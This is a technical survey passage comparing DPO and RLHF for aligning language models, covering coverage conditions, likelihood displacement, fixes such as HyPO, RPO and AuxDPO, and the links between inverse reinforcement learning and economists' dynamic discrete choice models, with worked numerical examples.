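Real training runs rarely meet the conditions of the equivalence theorem exactly. The two methods can then produce different policies, mainly because RLHF scores and penalises responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset.

### A response outside the comparisons

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a counterexample with three responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The data consist of one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is

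log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This loss is zero, its minimum, whenever b = 0 and a > 0. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), which produces the unseen response y₃ 90% of the time, has the same loss as (1, 0, 0). RLHF cannot produce (0.1, 0, 0.9), because its KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives y₃ any probability.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policies RLHF can produce with a reward model fitted to the data are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. DPO can therefore produce any policy that RLHF finds by exploiting an error in the reward model.

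A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, which narrows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ one time in a million. A reward model can overrate y₃ too, because the comparison carries no information about it. For RLHF to reach roughly the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), y₃'s learned reward would have to exceed y₁'s by about 15.3β. An error that size is implausibly large at β = 1, especially if developers clip the rewards, but at β = 0.1 it is about 1.5, which is fairly ordinary.

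The theorem also doesn't determine which minimiser training will find. The risk comes from shared parameters, because if each response had its own logit, the gradient would never raise the logit of y₃. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, using eight prompts and eight responses to each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. RLHF's reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

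Llama 2 7B showed a similar effect. After SFT on general instructions and DPO on a public set of safety comparisons, the model answered safely 55.4% of the time. The dataset's responses were unlike the ones the model would have written. An extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Running DPO on fresh responses from the model raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but a learned reward model had to label those responses.

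### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a general condition. They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy. Global coverage then means that, for some constant C,

π(y|x) ≤ C π_ref(y|x)

for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could reach. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) over the reference policy's responses. With global coverage, DPO's penalised score falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to C√ε.

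RLHF has a similar bound, but its C only has to hold for policies near the reference. This is because the KL divergence of RLHF's policy from the reference is at most 2R/β if the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward can be arbitrarily large.

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In the proof, the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂, and a policy's implicit rewards for both are too low by the same small amount. If that amount is 0.1 and β = 1, each response is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 times as likely as it should be, and the missing 10% of probability goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, the missing share is 63%. The DPO loss is still at its minimum, because the difference between the two implicit rewards is exactly right, but the penalised score is minus infinity, because the reference policy never produces y₃.

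These results explain the direction of the gap better than its size. There are about 10¹¹³ sequences of 24 GPT-2 tokens, so the reference policy must give some of them a probability below 10⁻¹¹³. If the model could learn to produce one of these every time, C would exceed 10¹¹³. RLHF's constant is smaller but still large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small KL divergence still allows very large ratios, and they conjecture that RLHF needs more than coverage of the optimal policy. (Raheja and Pochhi present coverage of the optimal policy as sufficient, which goes beyond what the theorem proves.)

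The analysis suggests penalising the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues do this in Hybrid Preference Optimisation (HyPO), which adds λ D_KL(π‖π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it from fresh, unlabelled responses. They trained two sizes of Pythia to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model and method | D_KL(π‖π_ref) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
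| 1.4B, HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B, DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO needs no reward model or value model, but it has to generate text during training, so it saves less time than DPO does.

### Unanimous labels

If every label favours y₁ over y₂, no finite reward difference minimises the DPO loss, whatever β is. A larger β only reduces how far the policy must move to reach a given loss.

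Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded preference is usually unanimous even when labellers would disagree. If labellers prefer y₁ 73% of the time, for example, five independent labels would all agree only about 21% of the time. Because the model shares parameters across prompts, conflicting labels on similar prompts can partly make up for the missing repeat labels, but this is not guaranteed.

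RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the reply of Azar and colleagues, who argue that in practice the separate reward model is an important source of regularisation, and that removing it can leave DPO's policy close to deterministic. If the reward model stops at a finite difference between two responses, β can still regularise the policy in the reinforcement learning stage. This argument depends on how networks behave in training and doesn't follow from the two objectives.

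IPO's finite targets solve the problem for the pairs in the data. In tests on arithmetic puzzles, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) found that DPO needed a larger β to avoid overfitting, while IPO's accuracy depended much less on β. (The paper is inconsistent about whether IPO also beat SFT on unfamiliar puzzles.)

A finite gap between two compared responses doesn't constrain the model's other responses. Song and colleagues prove that IPO needs global coverage too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO models did significantly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics after training on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper attributes this to KL regularisation failing outside the preference data.

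### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the consequences geometrically. Every reward function is a point in a space with one coordinate for each prompt-response pair. The implicit rewards of the policies the model can represent form a surface in that space, with no more dimensions than the model has parameters.

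If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. If not, then even with unlimited data DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(y,y') D_KL( p*(y,y') ‖ p(y,y') )

where n is the number of comparisons between y and y', and p* and p are the win probabilities under the true and implicit rewards. The result therefore depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

In their example, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have true rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. The model has a single parameter θ, and the three logits are θ, −θ and 0, so it can't raise y₁ without lowering y₂. If almost all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO gives y₁ the correct lead of 1 over y₃. At β = 1 this means θ = 1, which lowers the probability of y₂, the best response. The table compares this with DPO on equal numbers of all three pairs, and with RLHF on the true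 reward:

| Policy at β = 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons y₁ against y₃ | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| RLHF | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference. RLHF with the correct reward can't do this, because leaving the policy unchanged would score higher. But this comparison assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward even though the policy can't represent π*. In practice, the reward model is also a network of limited size.

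Gopalan and colleagues conclude from this example that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO, since the reference policy covers every response with C = 3. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient, but they assume that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. No value of θ makes it accurate in this example, so the two results are compatible. The failure also depends on the data containing some pairs of responses much more often than others. If pairs of different responses were sampled from this reference policy, each pair would appear about equally often, and DPO would improve on the reference policy, though by less than RLHF.

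To repair DPO, AuxDPO adds a trainable term δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response in the data, which can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. For a policy close to the reference, RLHF's optimum depends on the reward only through the average of r(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) over the reference policy's responses. Adding δ to the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the average of δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) over those responses is zero. AuxDPO penalises any departure from this condition.

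In the example, the true reward is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ absorbs. AuxDPO therefore gives θ = −0.5 whichever pairs dominate the data, and this raises the probability of y₂. RLHF's optimum at β = 1 is about θ = −1, twice as far from zero. The two methods agree only when β is large, a condition of the theorem, but DPO often uses β around 0.1.

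Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gain doesn't show that misspecification was DPO's main problem, because AuxDPO's free variable for each response could also help by absorbing labelling errors.

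### Preferred responses that lose probability

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

Such a fall is sometimes correct. In the running example, B beats A 73% of the time, but RLHF's optimal policy at β = 0.5 lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.16 because C is better still. Song and colleagues show that DPO can do this even when the best response is missing from the preference data. In an example based on theirs, the three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and equal probability under the reference policy. Labellers compare only the second and third. At β = 1, fitting their preferences shifts the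 weights towards the first feature. The best response's probability rises from 1/3 to 0.665, while those of the two compared responses fall to 0.245 and 0.090, which matches RLHF's optimum exactly.

What matters is where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

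| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; yes, Yeah |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No"; Yes |

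Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could make it say "Yes". Earlier work had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the initial SFT stage. But Razin and colleagues found it with a single prompt and one-token answers, with and without SFT, and with both DPO and IPO.

The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. The logit of token z is w_z·h, where h is the model's internal state and w_z is a fixed-length vector for that token. The softmax denominators cancel in the log-ratio of "No" to "Never", which leaves (w_No − w_Never)·h. A gradient step on h therefore moves it in the direction w_No − w_Never, and this changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

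w_z·(w_No − w_Never)

If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference, and the remaining direction may point towards some other token. Suppose each vector is a single number, 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference w_No − w_Never is 1. Adding this to h raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 for "Yes", "No" and "Never" become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the probability of "Yes" has risen far more.

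For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w and S_l be the sums of the internal states over the tokens of the winner and the loser:

CHES = S_w·S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A higher score means that the model's internal states for the two responses are more similar and that the preferred response is more likely to lose probability. The derivation treats these internal states as free parameters, which they aren't, but the score still identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in real datasets.

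In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall. Unlike DPO, RLHF has a safeguard against this shift, because harmful answers appear among the policy's samples as they become common, and a competent reward model gives them low scores.

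### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can be just as wrong about responses outside the data. In a 2024 study of scaling laws for direct alignment, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls under both DPO and IPO, as Gao and colleagues had found in RLHF. The decline often begins before the end of the first pass through the data.

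Developers can't detect such a decline from the DPO loss. When labellers compare only B and C, the policies (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and (0.900, 0.036, 0.064) have the same loss and would have the same accuracy on held-out pairs of B and C. But their expected true rewards are 1.35 and 0.16, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. Developers have to sample from a policy to see this difference or to measure its KL divergence. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes instead of one, DPO's policy drifted further from the reference than HyPO's did, although both losses contain the reference policy.

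### Pessimism through an added SFT term

Liu and colleagues (2024) derive a fix, Regularised Preference Optimisation (RPO), from the principle of pessimism described in the section on reward models. They consider the reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the trained policy the smallest advantage over a set of baseline responses.

1. For a reward r, the optimal policy's penalised score is β log Z(x). Its advantage over the baseline responses is β log Z(x) − E[r(x,y)], where the expectation is over the baseline responses.

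2. Substituting r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) turns this advantage into −β E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

3. Pessimism means minimising the DPO loss plus η times this advantage, where η sets the degree of caution. With the winners as the baseline responses, and without the constant term in π_ref, the loss is

ℓ_DPO − ηβ log π(y_w|x)

The added term is the SFT loss on the winning response. In the first counterexample, it adds 2.3ηβ to the loss of the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) and nothing to the loss of (1, 0, 0), so only (1, 0, 0) is now optimal. As with other pessimistic methods, the guarantee requires the data to cover only a good policy, not every policy that training could reach.

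Razin and colleagues confirm in their analysis that the SFT term also counteracts likelihood displacement, but in their safety experiment it worked less well than removing the similar pairs. The term can also do harm when the winner's probability should fall. In the example with three feature vectors, it would pull the policy back from the best response towards the mediocre one that won the comparison.

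### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues (2024) change the penalty instead. Write w for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). To the KL divergence they add the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when w is large:

D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y|x) (w − 1)²

Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

r(x,y) = β(w + log w) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels between winner and loser as before, so the only change to the DPO loss is that the implicit reward becomes β(w + log w) instead of β log w. If rewards differ by at most R, the optimal policy now has w ≤ 1 + R/β, while the KL penalty alone allows ratios up to e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. The new penalty therefore strongly discourages moving probability onto rare responses, which acts as a form of pessimism. The resulting guarantee again requires the data to cover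 only the policy we hope to match.

The rare response D from the section on reinforcement learning has an erroneous reward of 4. At β = 0.1, the chi-squared term cuts D's probability under the optimal policy from 99.96% to about 23 in a million, and C, the best of the other responses, gets 99%. But the term would reduce D's probability just as much if the reward of 4 were correct.

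## Inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice

Reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem in this form in 2000. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two motives. An inferred reward can help explain how people and animals learn, and developers can use it to train a machine to act in the same domain.

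Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's choices, so it offers little guidance in situations the demonstrator never faced, but a reward may still apply in them. Barnes and colleagues, for example, inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips on Google Maps. It captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

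### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

If every action earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so a constant reward such as zero is consistent with any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another trivial solution, which assigns a positive reward to whatever the demonstrator did and zero to everything else. More demonstrations don't rule out these solutions, because both would fit even if we knew the demonstrator's policy exactly.

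Real demonstrators also vary in their responses. In the section on SFT, experts wrote C (the apology with a new deadline) 70% of the time and B (the plain apology) 30%. If they choose only optimal responses, B and C must have the same reward. The assumption of perfect optimality therefore rules out the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but still allows a reward of zero for every response.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms every alternative by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it still assumes that the demonstrator's policy is clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart and colleagues later objected that demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the model's features always leave out something the demonstrator cared about.

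### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues proposed a probabilistic model in 2008. Let τ be a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and let f(τ) be its features, added up over the steps. The reward of the trajectory is θ·f(τ), where θ is a list of weights. If the actions alone determine what happens next, the model is

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(τ'))

with the sum over all possible trajectories. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is 2.72 times as likely, so good behaviour is common and bad behaviour is rare but possible. This is the multinomial logit formula with trajectories as the options. The zero reward now makes a definite prediction, that all trajectories are equally likely, and data can refute it.

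The name comes from another derivation of the same formula. Many distributions over trajectories match the average features of the demonstrations, and the model is the one with the highest entropy, as in the maximum entropy derivation of Bradley–Terry.

The likelihood has a simple gradient:

1. The log-probability of one demonstration τ is θ·f(τ) − log Σ exp(θ·f(τ')).

2. The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is f(τ).

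3. The derivative of the second is Σ f(τ') exp(θ·f(τ')) / Σ exp(θ·f(τ')), which is the average of f over the model's own trajectories.

4. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

gradient = average features of the demonstrations − expected features under the current policy

If a feature's average is higher in the demonstrations than in the policy's own behaviour, training raises the weight on that feature until the two averages match.

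In the running example, responses A, B and C have features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where the first number marks politeness and the second a new deadline. Suppose this time experts write A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. Their average features are (0.9, 0.6). With θ = (0, 0), the model gives each response a third of the time, so its average features are (0.67, 0.33). The gradient is the difference, (0.23, 0.27), so both weights rise. They settle at log 3 ≈ 1.10 for politeness and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the deadline, where the model reproduces the experts' 10%, 30% and 60%. If the experts never wrote A, the weight on politeness would grow without limit, just as unanimous comparisons push a reward model's outputs apart.

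The result depends on which features the model uses. If politeness were the only feature, the model would still match its average of 0.9, but it would give B and C 45% each because they are equally polite.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the held-out paths, according to Rawat and Rust.

When chance affects what happens next, the 2008 model multiplies exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probabilities of the chance events, which makes the modelled agent too fond of risk. If one action earns 2 for certain and another earns 4 or 0 with equal probability, both earn 2 on average. But the trajectories that start with the gamble have a combined weight of 0.5e⁴ + 0.5 ≈ 27.8, compared with e² ≈ 7.4 for the safe action, so the model gives the gamble a probability of 79%. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of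 trajectories with causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The corrected model gives each action a probability of 50%. The two models are equivalent when transitions are deterministic, as they are for text without tools.

### When to replace a bus engine

Economists had already met the same problem. In a 1987 paper, John Rust (the co-author of the survey above) modelled a manager who decides each period whether to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Maintenance gets more expensive as an engine's mileage grows. Replacing the engine is also expensive, but it resets the mileage. The economist sees the mileage and the decisions and wants to infer the costs. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses a version of this bus engine problem and calls it the standard benchmark for learning rewards in economics.

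Discrete choice models like McFadden's deal with a single choice, but here each decision also affects later ones. Rust's approach, called dynamic discrete choice, gives each action a reward r(s,a) that depends on the observed state s, plus a shock that the manager sees and the economist doesn't. The shock might reflect a mechanic's illness or an unusually empty garage. The shocks are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale β, drawn again each period.

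Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, leaving out the current shock. The manager picks the action with the largest Q plus shock. To find the value of being in state s before seeing the shocks, we need the average of this maximum. Take β = 1:

1. The maximum is at most t if every Q(s,a) + ε is at most t. A shock with mean zero is a standard Gumbel variable minus its average, c ≈ 0.577, so for each action the probability of this is exp(−e^(Q(s,a)−t−c)).

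2. The shocks are independent, so we multiply these probabilities and get exp(−e^(−t−c) Σ e^(Q(s,a))).

3. This is the distribution of a single mean-zero shock, moved to the right by log Σ e^(Q(s,a)). The average maximum is therefore log Σ e^(Q(s,a)).

For a general β, with a discount factor γ on the next period, the whole model is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/β)

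where s' is the next state and the sum runs over actions. These are the soft Bellman equations. An ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q in the second line, and the soft version approaches it as β goes to zero.

As a small example, suppose an engine is either new or worn. Keeping a new engine costs nothing this period, keeping a worn one costs 2, and in either case the engine is worn next period. Replacing an engine costs 3 and provides a new one for the next period. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, solving the equations gives V = −10.59 for a new engine and −11.94 for a worn one. For a worn engine:

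Q(keep) = −2 + 0.9 × (−11.94) ≈ −12.75

Q(replace) = −3 + 0.9 × (−10.59) ≈ −12.53

The manager replaces worn engines 55% of the time, although replacing one costs 1 more in the current period than keeping it. A manager who ignored the future would replace them 27% of the time.

Rust's algorithm estimates the costs with two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the costs to raise the likelihood of the observed decisions, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for each set of costs. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm also solves these equations each time it changes θ. It then calculates how often the resulting policy visits each state and uses these frequencies to compute the policy's expected features.

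### The correspondence

Maximum-entropy IRL has no shocks. Its agent earns r(s,a) plus β times the entropy of its policy in each state, and the best policy for that objective satisfies the same three equations. The terms match as follows:

| Dynamic discrete choice | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|
| utility from observed attributes | reward from features |
| conditional choice probability | policy |
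| scale of the Gumbel shocks, β | weight on entropy, β |
| choice-specific value | soft Q-function |
| expected value before the shocks | soft value function |
| a definite best choice that looks random from outside | a choice that is random |
| nested fixed point algorithm | alternating reward updates and soft planning |

The two models agree because the manager benefits from responding to the shocks. When the manager chooses action a, the shock for a is −β log π(a|s) on average. Averaged over actions, this is β times the entropy, so the bonus IRL adds for randomness equals the average benefit of private information in the economic model. In the example, it is 0.69 per period when the engine is worn.

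We can't distinguish the two accounts from behaviour alone, as we saw with random and perturbed utility. Rawat and Rust say that economists have no obvious reason to think people care about the entropy of their own choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the two fields reached the same form of policy through completely different analyses.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning. An economist who wants to predict how managers would respond to a tax on engines needs the managers' true reward, whereas an engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill can use any reward that reproduces it.

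### The duality for linear rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL has two descriptions, one as a maximum of entropy and one as a maximum of likelihood. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, prove that they are dual problems when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With β = 1, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We want the policy with the highest causal entropy H(π) whose expected features E_π[f] equal the demonstrations' average f_D. Giving each feature a Lagrange multiplier θ turns this into

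H(π) + θ·(E_π[f] − f_D)

2. For fixed θ, the policy that maximises this expression is the one that maximises entropy plus the reward θ·f. The maximum is V_θ(s₀) − θ·f_D, where V_θ(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state.

3. The dual problem is to minimise this over θ, or equivalently to maximise

θ·f_D − V_θ(s₀)

4. By the third soft Bellman equation, log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V_θ(s')] − V_θ(s). Added up over a demonstration with discounting, the values cancel on average except for the first. What remains is the demonstration's reward minus V_θ(s₀), so the expression in step 3 is the log-likelihood.

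The reward weights are therefore the multipliers on the feature constraints. The optimal values of the two problems differ only in sign. In the running example, the log-likelihood at the fitted weights is 0.9 × 1.10 + 0.6 × 0.69 − log 10 ≈ −0.90, and the entropy of the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.90.

Duality implies that the objective is concave in θ, so a gradient method can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Zeng, Hong and Garcia say that Rust's original likelihood, by contrast, can be non-concave on some of his data. Their objective averages over the true transition probabilities instead of using the transitions observed in the sample. When a language model generates text without tools, each token leads to only one possible next state, so this difference disappears.

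If the reward is a neural network, the duality no longer applies, and Zeng, Hong and Garcia prove only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The algorithm alternates one step of policy improvement with one update of the reward, which avoids solving the whole planning problem before each reward update. After K steps, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√K, plus a term for errors in estimating Q.

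### What behaviour can identify

The soft Bellman equations rule out the zero reward unless the behaviour is uniformly random, but they leave a great deal of freedom. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step without changing the optimal policy, for any function Φ of the state. They called this potential-based shaping. Over a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does.

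Cao and colleagues show how far the ambiguity goes when we know the policy, the transitions, γ and β exactly. For any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value function:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

With n states and k actions, we must find nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

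The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward β log π(a|s). In the bus example, this gives:

| | New, keep | New, replace | Worn, keep | Worn, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| log π | −0.16 | −1.94 | −0.81 | −0.59 |

Both rewards produce the same decisions. Under the second, however, replacing a worn engine is cheaper than keeping it, because that reward counts the future benefit of a new engine in the current period.

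The mistake shows when the environment changes. Suppose the supplier starts delivering worn engines, so replacing an engine no longer helps. The real manager would then replace worn engines 27% of the time, because of the shocks, while the second reward still predicts 55%. Shaping would have been harmless if the added term had depended on the actual next state, but we averaged it over the old transitions and treated the average as a fixed property of the action.

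Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. If we know that replacing an engine always costs 3, the observed probabilities determine the other two costs. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumed value still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions elsewhere.

Cao and colleagues prove that we can instead recover the reward up to a constant by observing choices made with the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. In the bus example with the bad supplier, the next engine is worn whatever the manager does, so the manager's choice depends only on current costs. From the replacement rates of 27% for worn engines and 5% for new ones, we can infer that replacing an engine costs 1 more than keeping it when it is worn and 3 more when it is new. Combining these differences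 with the original replacement rates, we can also infer that keeping a worn engine costs 2 more than keeping a new one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the two environments for recovering the reward up to a constant.

Another approach is to restrict the reward. In 2018, Fu and colleagues trained a model with separate parts for the reward and the shaping term. They proved that the model recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but training on the recovered reward produced a new crawling gait.

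### From steps to tokens

For a language model, s is the text so far, a is the next token, and s' is the two joined together. RLHF doesn't discount, so γ = 1, and it replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards π_ref. The soft Bellman equations become

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V(s')]/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)]/β)

with V = 0 once the response has ended. (*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, from 2018, had already derived soft Q-values for generating text token by token.) Taking logarithms in the second equation gives the result at the centre of *From r to Q*, in which Rafailov and colleagues reinterpret DPO:

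β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

The right-hand side is the token's soft advantage, which is its reward plus the change in the value of the text. When we sum this over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, V(x) = β log Z(x). As before, V(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so we get the DPO loss again. The reward may now come at any token instead of only at the end.

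We can check this by splitting the running example into two choices. The first is between a curt reply and an apology. After an apology, the second is between stopping and adding a new deadline. The reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to an apology and then 0.4 to adding a deadline, so the three complete replies have the same probabilities as before: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1, the value of the prompt is 1.03 and the value after an apology is log(0.6e + 0.4e²) ≈ 1.52.

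| Choice | π_ref | π* | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be curt | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Apologise | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Then stop | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.52 |
| Then add a deadline | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

For C, the two advantages add up to 0.97, which is its reward, 2, minus 1.03. For B, they add up to −0.03. The apology gets credit even if the whole reward arrives at the end, because good endings are likely to follow it.

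### Credit for single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is another form of the ambiguity in IRL. Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, so the conclusion holds even before any training on preferences, and it doesn't show whether the reward is sensible.

They also prove that token-level DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to shaping. This means we can't tell from the labels which tokens people valued. Suppose labellers give a reward of 1 as soon as the apology appears and another 1 for the deadline. The totals for A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2, so the labels, the optimal policy and the advantages in the table are the same as when the whole reward comes at the end. Observing a second environment wouldn't help here, because choosing a token always adds it to the text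 in the same way.

The advantages also depend on the reference policy. If that policy added a deadline after 95% of apologies instead of 40%, the deadline's advantage would fall from 0.48 to 0.03, even though the response and its reward would be unchanged. A small log-ratio can therefore mean either that a token is unimportant or that the reference policy was already likely to produce it.

All of this describes the optimal policy. The DPO loss for a comparison depends only on each response's total, so limited data may not determine how the total divides among tokens. If labellers compared only C with A, a policy that apologised 88% of the time, and still added a deadline after 40% of apologies, would have the same loss as π*, but all the credit would go to the apology. The division that training finds then depends on the network and on what it has learned from other comparisons.

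Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that the division can be sensible. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The token log-ratios changed at the wrong words and little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of examples. Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative and ask for a larger study.

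A second experiment tested whether searching for likely text works like searching for high reward. The formula for the advantage implies that it should, because the text with the highest probability under π* also has the highest value of reward plus β log π_ref. The experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which resembles over-optimisation of a learned reward.

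Rafailov and colleagues also use this framework to explain why preferred responses often lose probability during DPO. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

−β D_KL(π_ref‖π)

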